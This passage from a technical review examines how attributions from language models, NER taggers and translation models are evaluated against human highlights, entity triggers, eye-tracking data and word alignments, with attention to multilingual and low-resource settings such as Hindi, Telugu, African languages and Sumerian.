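Brandl and Eberle later gave the same sentences to four LLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters and asked them to name the words their answers were based on. The models wrote these explanations when prompted, so they are not attributions calculated from the models' internal workings. Agreement with the annotators was mostly moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. For Mistral it was only 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, although the model labelled sentiment almost as well in those languages (F1 of 0.96 and 0.97) as in English (0.98).

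### e-XNLI and projected highlights

Native annotators are expensive, so Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, generated highlights automatically for 15 languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Their dataset, e-XNLI, covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs already existed in all 15 languages as translations of one another. Zaman and Belinkov added the highlights in three steps:

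1. They ran saliency on an mBERT model for the English pairs, using the L2 norm and explaining the loss, because this setting had agreed best with human highlights on a similar English dataset.
2. They highlighted every English word with a score above 0.167, the threshold that had matched the human highlights best on that other dataset.
3. They used a word-alignment program to find the corresponding words in each translation and highlighted those.

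No person marked any of the words. The resulting highlights are a model's attributions for English, carried over into other languages.

Zaman and Belinkov then ran the same attribution method on each language and measured its average precision against the new highlights. English scored a perfect 1.0, but this result is circular because the English highlights are the words that the method scored above the threshold, so they must rank above all the others. Against independent human highlights, the method would get a perfect score only by luck.

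For the other languages, the score measures how well the method picks out corresponding words in a sentence and its translation. It was 0.77 for Spanish, 0.60 for Hindi, 0.58 for both Swahili and Urdu, and 0.54 for Chinese. A low score could come from the model, the attribution method or a bad alignment. Thai scored 0.93, which is suspiciously high given that mBERT labelled only 55% of the Thai pairs correctly. Thai does not put spaces between words, so the software may have treated long stretches of text as single words, leaving few items to rank.

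The direct evidence about human judgement comes from 30 examples in each of four languages. Annotators corrected the automatic highlights for these examples, and Zaman and Belinkov compared the corrected highlights with the originals.

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

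These scores probably make the highlights look better than they are. The annotators were the two authors and a colleague, and people editing an existing highlight are likely to leave doubtful words as they are. They also skipped examples the model had mislabelled. None of the four languages is among those with the least data, for which both the model and the word alignments are likely to be worse. Zaman and Belinkov urge caution in using the dataset. When they ranked attribution methods across languages, they used only its translations and did not treat it as a human standard for each language.

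A team could still save an expert's time by projecting human highlights from English and asking a native speaker to correct them. For Sumerian, alignment would be the least reliable step because so many English words have no direct equivalent.

### Native annotators in Hindi and Telugu

Native speakers have produced highlights for several languages with fewer resources than English, mostly for hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets for Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese, and mixtures of English with Tamil and Kannada. Its list includes no African language. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses another dataset, BullySent, with about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. Inconsistent spelling and transliteration in these posts make it harder to match the words a model's attributions highlight to those the annotators highlighted.

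*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for low-resource work. Three annotators per language marked the hateful words in 6,004 Hindi posts, 4,492 Telugu comments and 6,334 English posts. One Hindi post, which means "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark", shows why native speakers matter. Three LLMs picked out only "dogs", while the annotators also marked the expressions for feeling offended and barking, which are also insulting in Hindi.

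Rehman and colleagues trained XLM-R and MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, to detect hate speech. They explained the predictions with LIME and with their own method, which compares the model's output for the full text with its output for groups of one to three neighbouring words. The published formula gives a group a high score if the two outputs differ, so a slur that is enough to produce the label by itself would score low, though the code may work differently.

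The table gives token F1 against the human highlights. The last row is a rough estimate based on the average lengths of the texts and highlights.

| Explanation | Telugu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, LIME | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| XLM-R, word groups | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| XLM-R trained on the highlights, LIME | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, asked to name the words | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
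| Full system | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Marking every word | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Telugu's apparent lead in explanation quality may come entirely from its shorter texts. Its comments average only 6.5 words, of which annotators marked about three, so marking every word would do slightly better than the full system. In Hindi, where posts average 19 words, marking every word would do much worse. The averages include comments that aren't hateful, so the exact figures could be off, but the problem would be just as serious for short lines of Sumerian.

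The choice of attribution method also affected agreement more in Hindi than training the model on human highlights did. Switching from LIME to word groups raised agreement by 0.09 on the same XLM-R model. Training the model on the highlights raised the LIME score by less than 0.01.

The full system's explanations combine the top words from the trained classifier with words selected by Llama 3.1. Adding Llama's words makes the explanations more plausible, but those words are not evidence of what the classifier used. In Hindi, Llama's highlights matched human ones almost as well as the full system's did, yet Llama labelled only 52% of the posts correctly. Labelling every post "not hateful" would probably have been more accurate, since about two-thirds of the posts are not hateful. A model can evidently find insulting words without being able to tell whether a post is hateful.

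Training can push agreement much higher. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained a classifier's attention weights to match the human highlights, and the precision of the attention for words about identity rose from 0.265 to 0.938. High agreement is expected here because the training rewards it directly. A separate test would have to establish that the classifier's label depends on the words it has learned to attend to.

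### Annotators who mark different words

If two people mark different words, a model cannot match both. The table compares how well annotators agreed on which words to mark, using measures that all correct for chance agreement. The figures for Portuguese and for the English dataset HateXplain come from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Language | Annotators per text | Agreement |
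|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Rehman and colleagues | English | 3 | 0.85 |
| | Hindi | 3 | 0.83 |
| | Telugu | 3 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, Jørgensen and colleagues | English | 2 | 0.73 |
| | Danish | 2 | 0.71 |
| | Italian | 2 | 0.64 |
| Offensive comments, HateBRXplain | Portuguese | 2 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech, HateXplain | English | 3 | 0.49 |
| Climate claims, Brandl and Eberle | English | 3 | 0.36 |

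The highest agreement figures partly reflect the training annotators received. Agreement among Rehman and colleagues' annotators was at first between 61% and 80%, so the team gave them more guidance and had them mark the texts again. This makes the data more consistent, but it may also have taught the annotators a convention that other native speakers would not follow.

Agreement among human annotators gives a sense of what to expect from a model, but a study with only one expert can't measure it. On the climate claims, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so the best LLM's kappa of 0.24 with the annotators is not as low as it seems.

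Researchers usually merge annotators' marks into a single reference, and how they merge them affects the model's score. Muscato and colleagues describe a post attacking supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, one marking six words and the other five. A third called it merely offensive and marked eight, including "idiot", which neither of the others marked. Keeping the words that at least two people marked gives six words and leaves out "idiot". Keeping every word that anyone marked gives nine. One of the models highlighted those nine, so it scores an IoU of 1 against the larger set and 0.67 against the smaller one.

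A third option is to keep the share of annotators who marked each word, so that "idiot" counts for one third. This preserves the disagreement but requires several annotators per text. It also preserves any noise, which Muscato and colleagues say may come from annotation errors, unreliable annotators or the limits of the annotation framework.

Annotators can differ systematically. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected highlights from six groups, balanced by age and ethnicity, for sentiment and common-sense reasoning. The groups marked different words, and the 16 models tested agreed best with older annotators, white annotators or both. Larger models tended to agree less with people. A model compared with highlights from a few speakers of one dialect or generation could therefore look better or worse than it would if compared with highlights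 from the rest of the community. In Assyriology, two experts from the same school may similarly share a reading that others dispute.

### When the model chose another label

A human highlight normally justifies the correct label. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *UNIREX* that it is therefore an unreliable guide when the model predicts a different label. When the tagger called Florence a person because of "Aunt", an accurate explanation should have low agreement with the expert, who marked "in". An explanation that matched the expert's highlight would hide the cause of the mistake.

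Studies differ in whether they score texts that the model got wrong. Brandl and Eberle scored only the texts that the LLMs had labelled correctly. Stevens and Su scored every edit, including those their classifier had missed. Jørgensen and colleagues also used all 250 sentences in each language, which may have affected their comparison. The mBERT model that they trained on English got 30% of the Danish reviews wrong and 19% of the English ones, so the human highlights in Danish more often supported the opposite of the model's answer. With SHAP, the model's overlap with the ranked words was also lower in Danish (0.44) than in English (0.52).

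Leaving out the examples that the model mislabels makes the comparison cleaner but removes the cases a team most needs to understand. It also removes far more examples in a low-resource language. Zaman and Belinkov's mBERT model labelled 81% of the English pairs correctly but only 51% of the Swahili ones, so this rule would discard almost half of the Swahili pairs and probably keep the easier ones.

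Chan and colleagues note that, ideally, people would judge the explanation of whatever the model predicted. This would require too much annotation during training, because the predictions keep changing, but it is feasible for a finished tagger with fifty test sentences. An expert could first mark the evidence for the correct label and then, where the tagger was wrong, mark what might have suggested its answer. Reporting agreement separately for correct and incorrect predictions would show whether it fell because the tagger made more mistakes or because it used unexpected evidence for correct labels.

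### Eye movements instead of highlights

People don't always know which words influenced them, and marking them takes time. Eye-tracking avoids asking readers by using a camera to record where they look and software to add up the time they spend on each word. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) describes how to compare people's attention when reading LLM answers with a language model's attention weights. Each answer gets two lists of numbers, one for the readers and one for the model. For the model's list, the researchers add up the weights of the subwords in each word, then scale the sums within each sentence to show each word's share of the total.

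*WebQAmGaze* (2023) used ordinary webcams to record the eye movements of people reading in several languages and answering questions. The measurements were less precise than those from laboratory eye-trackers but followed similar patterns. They also helped predict whether a participant would answer correctly, which suggests that they contain some information about how people use a text. For a language with many speakers but few trained annotators, such as Yorùbá, webcams could be a cheap way to collect reading data from more people.

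However, the time a reader spends on a word doesn't reliably show whether they used it as evidence, because readers also spend longer on words that are long, rare or hard to understand. An Assyriologist might stare at a damaged or ambiguous sign that has nothing to do with the label, and pass quickly over a familiar {ki} that determines the label. An ordinary eye-tracking record also has only one set of reading times for the whole sentence, so it can't separate the evidence for "Florence" as a place from the evidence for "Sidney" as a person. Highlights can provide the separate evidence that tagging and translation need for every output word.

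## Taggers compared with clues that people mark

Attributions are harder to compare with a person's marks when they come from a tagger than when they come from a model that gives a whole text one label. Researchers have nevertheless asked people to mark the clues to a name's type. They have also hidden either the names or their context from both models and people, and have used existing word labels as the human reference. Nearly all of this work is on English.

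### Why tags are hard to explain

The word "Florence" is usually the best evidence that it names a place. An attribution that puts nearly all its weight on the name may be faithful, but it gives an expert little to check. If a study counts the name as marked, almost any tagger's attributions will appear to match the human ones. Excluding the name leaves only the small scores on the other words to compare, and those may be mostly noise.

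Multi-word names add another difficulty, because the label on one word depends on the labels beside it. Many taggers end in a conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of labels y:

score(y) = Σₜ s(t, yₜ) + Σₜ T(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here s(t, yₜ) is the network's score for giving word t the label yₜ, and T is a learned bonus or penalty for one label following another. Suppose the network scores "Bell" in "Sidney Bell" at 1.2 for B-PER and 1.0 for I-PER. If "Sidney" is B-PER and T adds 2 for continuing a name but nothing for starting another, I-PER totals 3.0 and B-PER 1.2, so the tagger labels "Bell" I-PER. An attribution for the network's score of 1.0 leaves out the 2 from T, without which the label would have been B-PER.

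*EXSEQREG*, a method for explaining Turkish and Finnish taggers, avoids this by explaining the whole name at once. The Turkish name "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu" (a stadium) has four words with 13 possible labels each, which makes 13⁴ or 28,561 possible sequences. The method keeps only those that label all four words as a single name. With three types of name, that leaves three sequences, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. A researcher can then ask why the tagger labelled the name as a place and not an organisation. But the method takes the name's boundaries as given, so it can't explain why the tagger included "Stadyumu" in the name.

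### Words that give a name away

In *TriggerNER*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) left the name out of the human reference and asked crowdworkers to mark "entity triggers", the other words in the sentence that help a reader recognise the name. In a sentence about lunch at a restaurant called Rumble Fish, the triggers are "had ... lunch at" and "where the food". The word "fantastic" isn't included, because a reader doesn't need it to recognise a restaurant.

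The crowdworkers saw the name's type in place of the name, so they were explaining an answer they already knew. Three people marked each name, and the team kept only the words that all three had marked. This produced 10,938 triggers for 5,134 names in English news and 3,770 triggers for 1,991 chemicals and diseases in medical articles. The news triggers average 1.4 words. Requiring all three people to agree probably makes them too short, and a tagger that relied on a word marked by only two of the three would seem to be using the wrong evidence.

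Lin and colleagues collected the triggers to train taggers, not to check them. With triggers for 20% of the news training sentences, their tagger reached an F1 of 0.860. An ordinary tagger, trained without triggers, needed 70% of the sentences to reach 0.861. The marked words help a tagger that learns from them, but this doesn't show that an ordinary tagger uses them.

Lee, Selvam and colleagues (2021), in *AutoTriggER*, came closer to a comparison by getting an attribution method to choose the triggers:

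1. A parser splits the sentence into phrases, and the software discards any phrase that contains the name.
2. A language model replaces the words around a phrase with plausible alternatives, 20 times.
3. Each time, the software replaces the phrase with padding and measures how far the probability of the name's correct labels falls.
4. The two phrases with the largest average fall become the triggers.

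The team then trained taggers on either the human or the automatic triggers. With RoBERTa on the medical articles and 5% of the training data, the automatic triggers gave an F1 of 0.769 and the human triggers gave 0.758. With 20% of the data, the scores were 0.842 and 0.839. With an older recurrent network, the human triggers did slightly better on the same articles.

Lee and colleagues suggest that human triggers may affect the label less because they do not "mimic what the model thinks". That is possible, but the automatic triggers were unbroken phrases, while people usually marked scattered words, and the form alone could explain such small differences. The team had both kinds of trigger for the same sentences, so they could have tested this more directly with an agreement score, but they published only the taggers' F1 scores and some examples.

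Both teams estimate that marking triggers as well as names takes about 1.5 times as long as marking names alone. Lin and colleagues considered the extra time worthwhile. Lee and colleagues found that, with RoBERTa, people's time might be better spent labelling more names. A project with one or two experts may therefore get more from triggers as a check on the tagger than as training data. Asking people to accept or reject automatic triggers is quicker and improved the taggers, but the accepted triggers would make a poor reference because people see the software's answer first.

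### Hiding the name or its context

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well taggers could label names in English text using only the word itself or only the words around it. The table gives F1 scores. The taggers tested on Wikipedia were trained on news.

| Tagger | Available evidence | News | Wikipedia | Older news |
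|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Word and context | 0.910 | 0.636 | 0.909 |
| Simple classifier | Word only | 0.772 | 0.534 | 0.734 |
| Recurrent network | Context only | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.611 |
| BERT | Word and context | 0.925 | 0.752 | 0.967 |
| BERT | Word only | 0.803 | 0.580 | 0.765 |
| BERT | Context only | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.735 |

The word alone beat the context alone in every case. Even a lookup table of names from the training data did better than the context-only recurrent network. One reason is that about 65% of the name words in the news test also appear in the training data, compared with 42% for Wikipedia. The measured gap for BERT is probably too large, because the team masked words only during testing, so the model had not learned to handle the mask.

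People would be unlikely to mark some of the useful context. In the news test, 32% of organisations appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1". One line of a sports table has "Celta Vigo" followed by a row of numbers. With "Celta" hidden, the context-only network correctly chose "organisation", but people thought the missing word wasn't a name. An accurate attribution for that decision would look as odd as the one for the full-stop rule.

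Three annotators guessed the type of each hidden word, the same task the network had. They were right on 17 of 20 words that the context-only network had labelled correctly. On 200 words it had mislabelled, a majority chose the right type for 47 and the same wrong type for 111, and there was no majority for the other 42. BERT, which also couldn't see the hidden word, was right on about 66% of the 47 words that people got right and 49% of the other 153.

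Agarwal and colleagues conclude that neither model learns the same contextual clues as people. Their results show that people and models succeed on different sentences, but it is less certain which words made the difference, because nobody marked the clues. They also hid only one word at a time, which often left part of the name visible. In "Yangon Institute of Technology", for example, annotators could still see "Yangon" and "of Technology" when "Institute" was hidden.

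The human results suggest a risk in asking people to mark the clues to a type they already know. If they could not have worked out the type from the context, they may mark clues that would not otherwise have convinced them. The 200 words were hard cases, so this should happen less often in ordinary text.

People did better with the word alone, labelling 132 of the same 200 words correctly. Some of their mistakes came from conventions in the dataset, where "Philadelphia" is usually labelled as an organisation because it refers to a sports team. An expert who marked evidence that "Philadelphia" was a place would disagree with the tagger, even if both had interpreted the sentence correctly.

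The team also built a tagger with two adjustable weights, or gates, one for the word and one for its context. For names, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the label was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 for correct labels and 0.651 for incorrect ones, which the team interprets as over-reliance on the word. But the context gate was larger on average in both cases, which by itself would suggest that the tagger relies more on context. Internal weights like these are therefore hard to interpret without tests that hide part of the input.

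Another option is to test taggers on names that suggest the wrong entity type. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) gives the example "Madrid won her first campaign in 1978", about a politician named Patricia Madrid. A tagger that labels Madrid a place has ignored "her" and "campaign", which we can see without computing attributions. BERT-based taggers did much better than others on such sentences but slightly worse on standard tests, so using context evidently doesn't raise a tagger's score on standard tests.

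*A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) replaced names with random strings and found that taggers learn less from context when the training data covers most of the names they will later have to tag. The same officials and towns often recur in administrative archives, so a tagger trained on such an archive could agree poorly with an expert's marks on the context simply because it had memorised the names.

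### Word labels as a ready-made reference

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, scored attributions directly against existing human word labels. They trained classifiers to decide whether a sentence expressed uncertainty or contained a grammatical error. The datasets had labels on the uncertain or incorrect words, but the classifiers were given only the sentence labels. Each of the three datasets contains between 19,542 and 38,692 English sentences.

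The table shows mean average precision for the labelled words.

| Source of the word scores | Uncertainty | Learner essays (FCE) | Mixed essays (BEA 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Best attention head | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Added attention layer | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Added layer, sharpened | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Agreement was much higher for uncertainty, probably because words such as "may" and "seems" are themselves the evidence. A grammatical error often depends on several words, and the annotator labels only some of them.

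The sharpened layer squares each word's raw score ãᵢ before dividing by the total:

aᵢ = ãᵢ² / Σₖ ãₖ²

Sharpening concentrates the attention on fewer words. In one example, the unsharpened layer gave every word 0.99, while the sharpened one gave 0.99 to "may" and "seems" and less than 0.2 to almost every other word. Both classifiers were about equally good at finding uncertain sentences, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed how much they differed in their agreement with people.

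The added layers also had an advantage because their training encouraged scores that look like word labels. It pushed the lowest word score in each sentence towards 0 and, in positive sentences, the highest towards 1. Bujel and colleagues say their comparison measures plausibility, and they leave open whether the scores are faithful.

The cut-off also affected the results. On the BEA essays, LIME ranked words slightly better than chance, but its F1 was 0.02, below the random score of 0.17. The team had chosen the cut-off on separate development data, and it evidently did not suit the test sentences.

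A low-resource project could do something similar with sentences it has already tagged. It could train a classifier to detect whether a sentence contains a place name, then check whether the attribution picks out that name. This would test the attribution method in a new language with little extra work, but it would not show which context words a tagger uses.

### The edges and endings of names

A tagger's attributions might be especially unstable where its predictions of where a name starts or ends are uncertain. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* that existing methods give unreliable explanations around boundaries. They tested LIME and SHAP on a dataset of Chinese texts about atopic dermatitis, a skin disease, with 1,219 samples and 5,521 names of 13 types.

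The results don't establish that the boundaries are the problem. After small changes to the input, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for SHAP, but these figures combine words near boundaries with all the others. A direct test would measure the correlation separately for the first, middle and last tokens of each name.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of a name's score that fell on its first and last tokens, which was 0.63 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. They count a higher share as better, partly because the last character of a Chinese medical term often carries more of the meaning. But the share is always 1 for a two-token name, and a tagger might correctly rely on the middle tokens of a longer name.

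The combination of LIME and SHAP scored 0.992 for robustness, the same as SHAP alone and above LIME's 0.977. This test added noise to the finished scores rather than the text, so it mainly measures whether the scores were far enough apart to keep their order. Training with explanation signals raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.41 percentage points across five taggers, and gains that small could be due to chance. The published training procedure also takes its explanations from attention, not from the LIME and SHAP combination. No one marked clues in the text to compare with the taggers' explanations.

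The ending of a name can be a clue to its type. In Finnish, "in China" is one word, *Kiinassa*, whose ending means "in". *EXSEQREG* scores such grammatical features by removing one at a time from a name and measuring how the probability of each type changes. It compares these scores with the rules that linguists wrote for an existing Finnish tagger. A feature counts as a human clue to a type if the rules for that type refer to it. The comparison covers 19 features.

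| Type of name | Chosen by both | Only by the method | Only by the rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Organisation | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| Person | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.53 |
| Product | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Time | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |

Together, these five rows contain 18 matches, and random choices would produce about 14, so the result for locations is much more encouraging than the overall one. The five rows give an F1 of 0.49, but the paper reports a total F1 of 0.43, apparently because its total includes a sixth type. Rules are still an attractive reference for a language with few experts, because linguists write them once and a script can apply them to every name. The Sumerian project had similar rules for its tagger.

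The researchers also trained new taggers on data with features removed. They expected that removing either of the two top-ranked features for locations would do more harm than removing a lower-ranked one, but on average it did about one point less harm to F1. They suggest that related features made up for the loss. A newly trained tagger can learn to use such substitutes, so this result doesn't show that the original tagger ignored the two features.

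### What a low-resource test would need

No published study appears to have compared a tagger's attributions with human-marked clues, or run name-only and context-only tests, in the languages of MasakhaNER, a collection of African news with labelled names. In 2020, Lin and colleagues listed transferring triggers to low-resource languages as future work.

The data for such a test exists. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset that *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes as the first large, high-quality public one for named entity recognition in ten African languages. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) followed it. The taggers are also good enough to be worth explaining. In *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), the best F1 was 0.884 for Yorùbá and 0.756 for Wolof, both from a model trained on many languages at once. The best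 models trained on each dataset alone scored 0.804 and 0.693.

A sound test would show each sentence, with the whole name hidden, to at least three native speakers. They would guess the name's type, with "cannot tell" as a required option, and only then mark the words that led to their guess. If most of them choose "cannot tell", there are no human clues to compare with the tagger's, and it is not an error for the tagger to rely on the name.

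The sentences should include names that are missing from the training data and names like "Madrid" that can belong to more than one type. The team should replace each name with several random strings in turn, rerunning the tagger each time. If the label usually stays the same, the tagger is probably getting it from the context, and the team can then check whether it uses the words that people marked. However, some taggers may call every unknown capitalised word a person, so the team should check that the labels still vary with the context.

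The toolkit should explain the entity type that the tagger chose for the name as a whole. The results should report the share of the attribution score that falls on the name. Separately, they should report how well the model's attributions agree with the human-marked clues in the remaining words, alongside the agreement expected by chance. In a language like Finnish, the team must also decide beforehand whether a case ending belongs to the name or to its context, because hiding *Kiinassa* ("in China") also hides the ending *-ssa* ("in"), which is a clue to the name's type.

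Two hundred sentences would be a reasonable minimum. If the tagger kept its label in half of them, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. With 51 sentences, the size of the Assamese test set mentioned earlier, it would be about 14 points.

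## Translation models compared with human word alignments and error marks

Some translations, unlike tagging data, come with a human reference for checking model attributions. Before neural networks, translation software depended on word alignments, records of which source words correspond to which words of the translation. Programs produced most alignments, and researchers aligned some sentences by hand to check the programs, as Li explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022). A hand-made alignment can also serve as a human attribution for every word a model translates. The errors that people mark in finished translations can serve as another reference.

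### From a grid of scores to an alignment

The simplest way to turn a translation model's grid of attributions into an alignment is to link each output word to the source word with the highest score in its row. The second column below shows the result for the earlier example, in which a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. The third column shows what an annotator might mark. Annotators often grade links as sure or possible, and the link between *zijn* ("his") and "her" is doubtful.

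| Output word | Highest-scoring source word | Human link |
|---|---|---|
| De | her | The (sure) |
| leraar | teacher | teacher (sure) |
| verliest | loses | loses (sure) |
| zijn | her | her (possible) |
| baan | job | job (sure) |

The alignment error rate (AER) compares the two sets of links:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links from the scores, S the set of sure human links, and P the set of all human links, sure or possible. Here A has five links, three of them in S and four in P, and S has four links. The AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%. A perfect alignment scores 0%. Missing a possible link doesn't count as an error, but including one slightly lowers any AER above zero. Without the possible link from *zijn* to "her", the AER here would be 25%.

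AER counts only the link from *De* to "her" as a mistake. It counts the link from *zijn* to "her" as correct, even though the model got the pronoun wrong, because it measures word correspondence, not translation quality. It also doesn't measure the influence of *leraar*, the masculine noun that may have caused the error.

Choosing only one source word per output word also makes some correct alignments impossible. Li's example is the German word *übermorgen*, which means "the day after tomorrow". A model translating from English into German would need to link that one word to four English words. Researchers often train a second model in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, which helps but doubles the training.

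As with other agreement scores, chance matches are more likely in short sentences. If every output word has exactly one sure link, AER is the share of words linked wrongly. Random links would then give an AER of about 95% for a source sentence of 20 words but 80% for a five-word line of Sumerian.

### Attention and gradients in three language pairs

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used alignment error rate (AER) to compare attribution methods. They trained models on 1.9 million German-English, 1.1 million English-French and 0.4 million Romanian-English sentence pairs, and had hand-made alignments for 508, 447 and 248 test sentences, respectively.

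The table gives the AER for German to English, in per cent, for three types of network. The researchers chose the signed gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding and adds up the results. They call it saliency, but it is a form of input times gradient. The unsigned gradient, from earlier work, averages the absolute values of the gradient. Smoothing adds random noise to the embeddings, repeats the calculation 30 times and averages the scores.

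| Attribution method | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Signed gradient | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Signed gradient, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Unsigned gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Unsigned gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |

The transformer's error rate ranges from 36.4% to 77.7% on the same sentences, depending on the attribution method. A team that tried only the plain signed gradient might have concluded that the transformer hardly uses the corresponding source words. The smoothed result suggests that the method was mostly at fault. Ding and colleagues think that a transformer's output is so nonlinear that the gradient at a single point is a poor measure of a word's overall effect.

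One weakness of smoothing is that someone has to choose the amount of noise. The researchers chose it using 30 of the German-English test sentences, so the 36.4% may make the method look slightly better than it is. For one sentence they plotted, doubling the noise made the alignment almost random.

The sign of the gradient can also matter. In one example, the German word *nur* ("only") had no counterpart in the English reference, but the unsigned gradient gave it a high score for several English words, including "should". The signed gradient showed that *nur* made "should" less likely. Human alignments cannot record negative influence, so a method that reports only the size of an effect can score lower against them for detecting it.

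Romanian had the least training data but some of the most encouraging results. The smoothed signed gradient on the convolutional network had an alignment error rate (AER) of 27.2% when links from both directions were merged, slightly better than the 27.9% of GIZA++, a program built for alignment. But the Romanian data still had 0.4 million sentence pairs, about twelve times what Bansal and colleagues had for Sumerian. The transformer, the design most people now use, did worse, with an AER of 32.7%.

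These results are now mainly of historical interest. Li reports that by 2020 a method based on attention had reached an AER of 17.9% for German and English, lower than GIZA++'s 18.7%, and a system trained on alignments had reached 11.4%. But the attention method reads its weights when the model receives a word as input for the next step, after the model has chosen that word. The weights may accurately show which source word the output word corresponds to, but they can't be the reason the model chose it, so a lower AER doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

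### The human translation or the model's own

Hand-made alignments are based on a human translation, which usually differs from what a model would produce. Ding and colleagues got the results above by forced decoding, in which the software feeds the human translation to the model word by word and computes attributions for each word's probability. These attributions can be compared directly with the hand-made links, but they could be noisy for words to which the model assigns very low probability.

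The researchers also let the models translate freely and applied the attribution methods to the output. The alignment error rate (AER) fell from 36.4% to 26.6% for the German-English transformer with the smoothed signed gradient, and from 27.3% to 13.7% for the convolutional network. The researchers suggest that it fell because the models were more confident about their own words and produced more literal translations, which are easier to align.

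The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because nobody had aligned the models' own translations by hand. The researchers instead ran an automatic aligner in both directions, counting the links found both ways as sure and the rest as possible. The lower error rates therefore measure agreement with another program, which may make some of the same mistakes.

Forced decoding is likely to cause more trouble in a low-resource language, where a model's output is often far from the reference. One Sumerian model, for example, wrote "255" in place of "under". Ding and colleagues say the best test would use human alignments of the model's own output, but they couldn't afford it. Many projects could afford to have an expert align fifty short lines this way, though the expert would need the option of leaving a word such as "255" unlinked.

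Ding and colleagues point out a further problem with raw attention weights. The model computes them before it chooses the next word, so they are the same whichever word it chooses. If a model were about to start its translation with "Monthy" and the software forced it to write "barley", the attention weights for that step would not change. Gradient methods can give the two words different scores.

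### Correct translations that don't match the alignment

Some words, such as "of" and "under" in the Sumerian example, have no counterpart to align with. Alignment programs link such words to an artificial "null" word, but every row of the attribution grid has a highest score, even when the word has no counterpart.

Even when a word has a clear counterpart, translating it well may depend on other words. When "the man" is translated into French as *l'homme*, an annotator would probably link "the" to *l'* and "man" to *homme*. But the form of the French article depends on the noun, so a model has to consider "man" before writing *l'*. Li cites this as a case where attention weights covering the whole phrase are arguably better than the separate links.

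Li also describes a study by Ghader and Monz that compared attention with human alignments for different parts of speech. Attention that matched the alignment was associated with better predictions more often for nouns than for verbs, yet the model translated verbs more accurately on average. A verb's form can depend on its subject, tense and object, so attending to words other than the aligned verb may help the model translate it well. Ding and colleagues add that training attention to match alignments sometimes made a model lose important information.

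A model can also predict a word mainly from its earlier output. After "ladies and", it can produce "gentlemen" with little information from the source. In another study that Li describes, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the earlier output. When a prediction depended mostly on the earlier output, attention most often linked the word to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. They suspect that attention goes there when the model doesn't need the source. Such a link is an error when compared with a human alignment, although it may accurately show that the source mattered little.

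Ding and colleagues list three possible causes of a mismatch: the model, the attribution method and the ambiguity of the alignment. They could not separate these causes, and they advise against using word alignment to judge attribution methods. They recommend simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

### The smallest set of words that is enough

One way to include the earlier output is to look for the smallest set of words, from either side, that leads the model to the same next word. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, call such a set a rationale. Checking every possible set would take too long, so their method builds one up greedily:

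1. It starts with no words at all.
2. It tries adding each available word and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the word to be explained.
3. It repeats this until that word becomes the model's top prediction.

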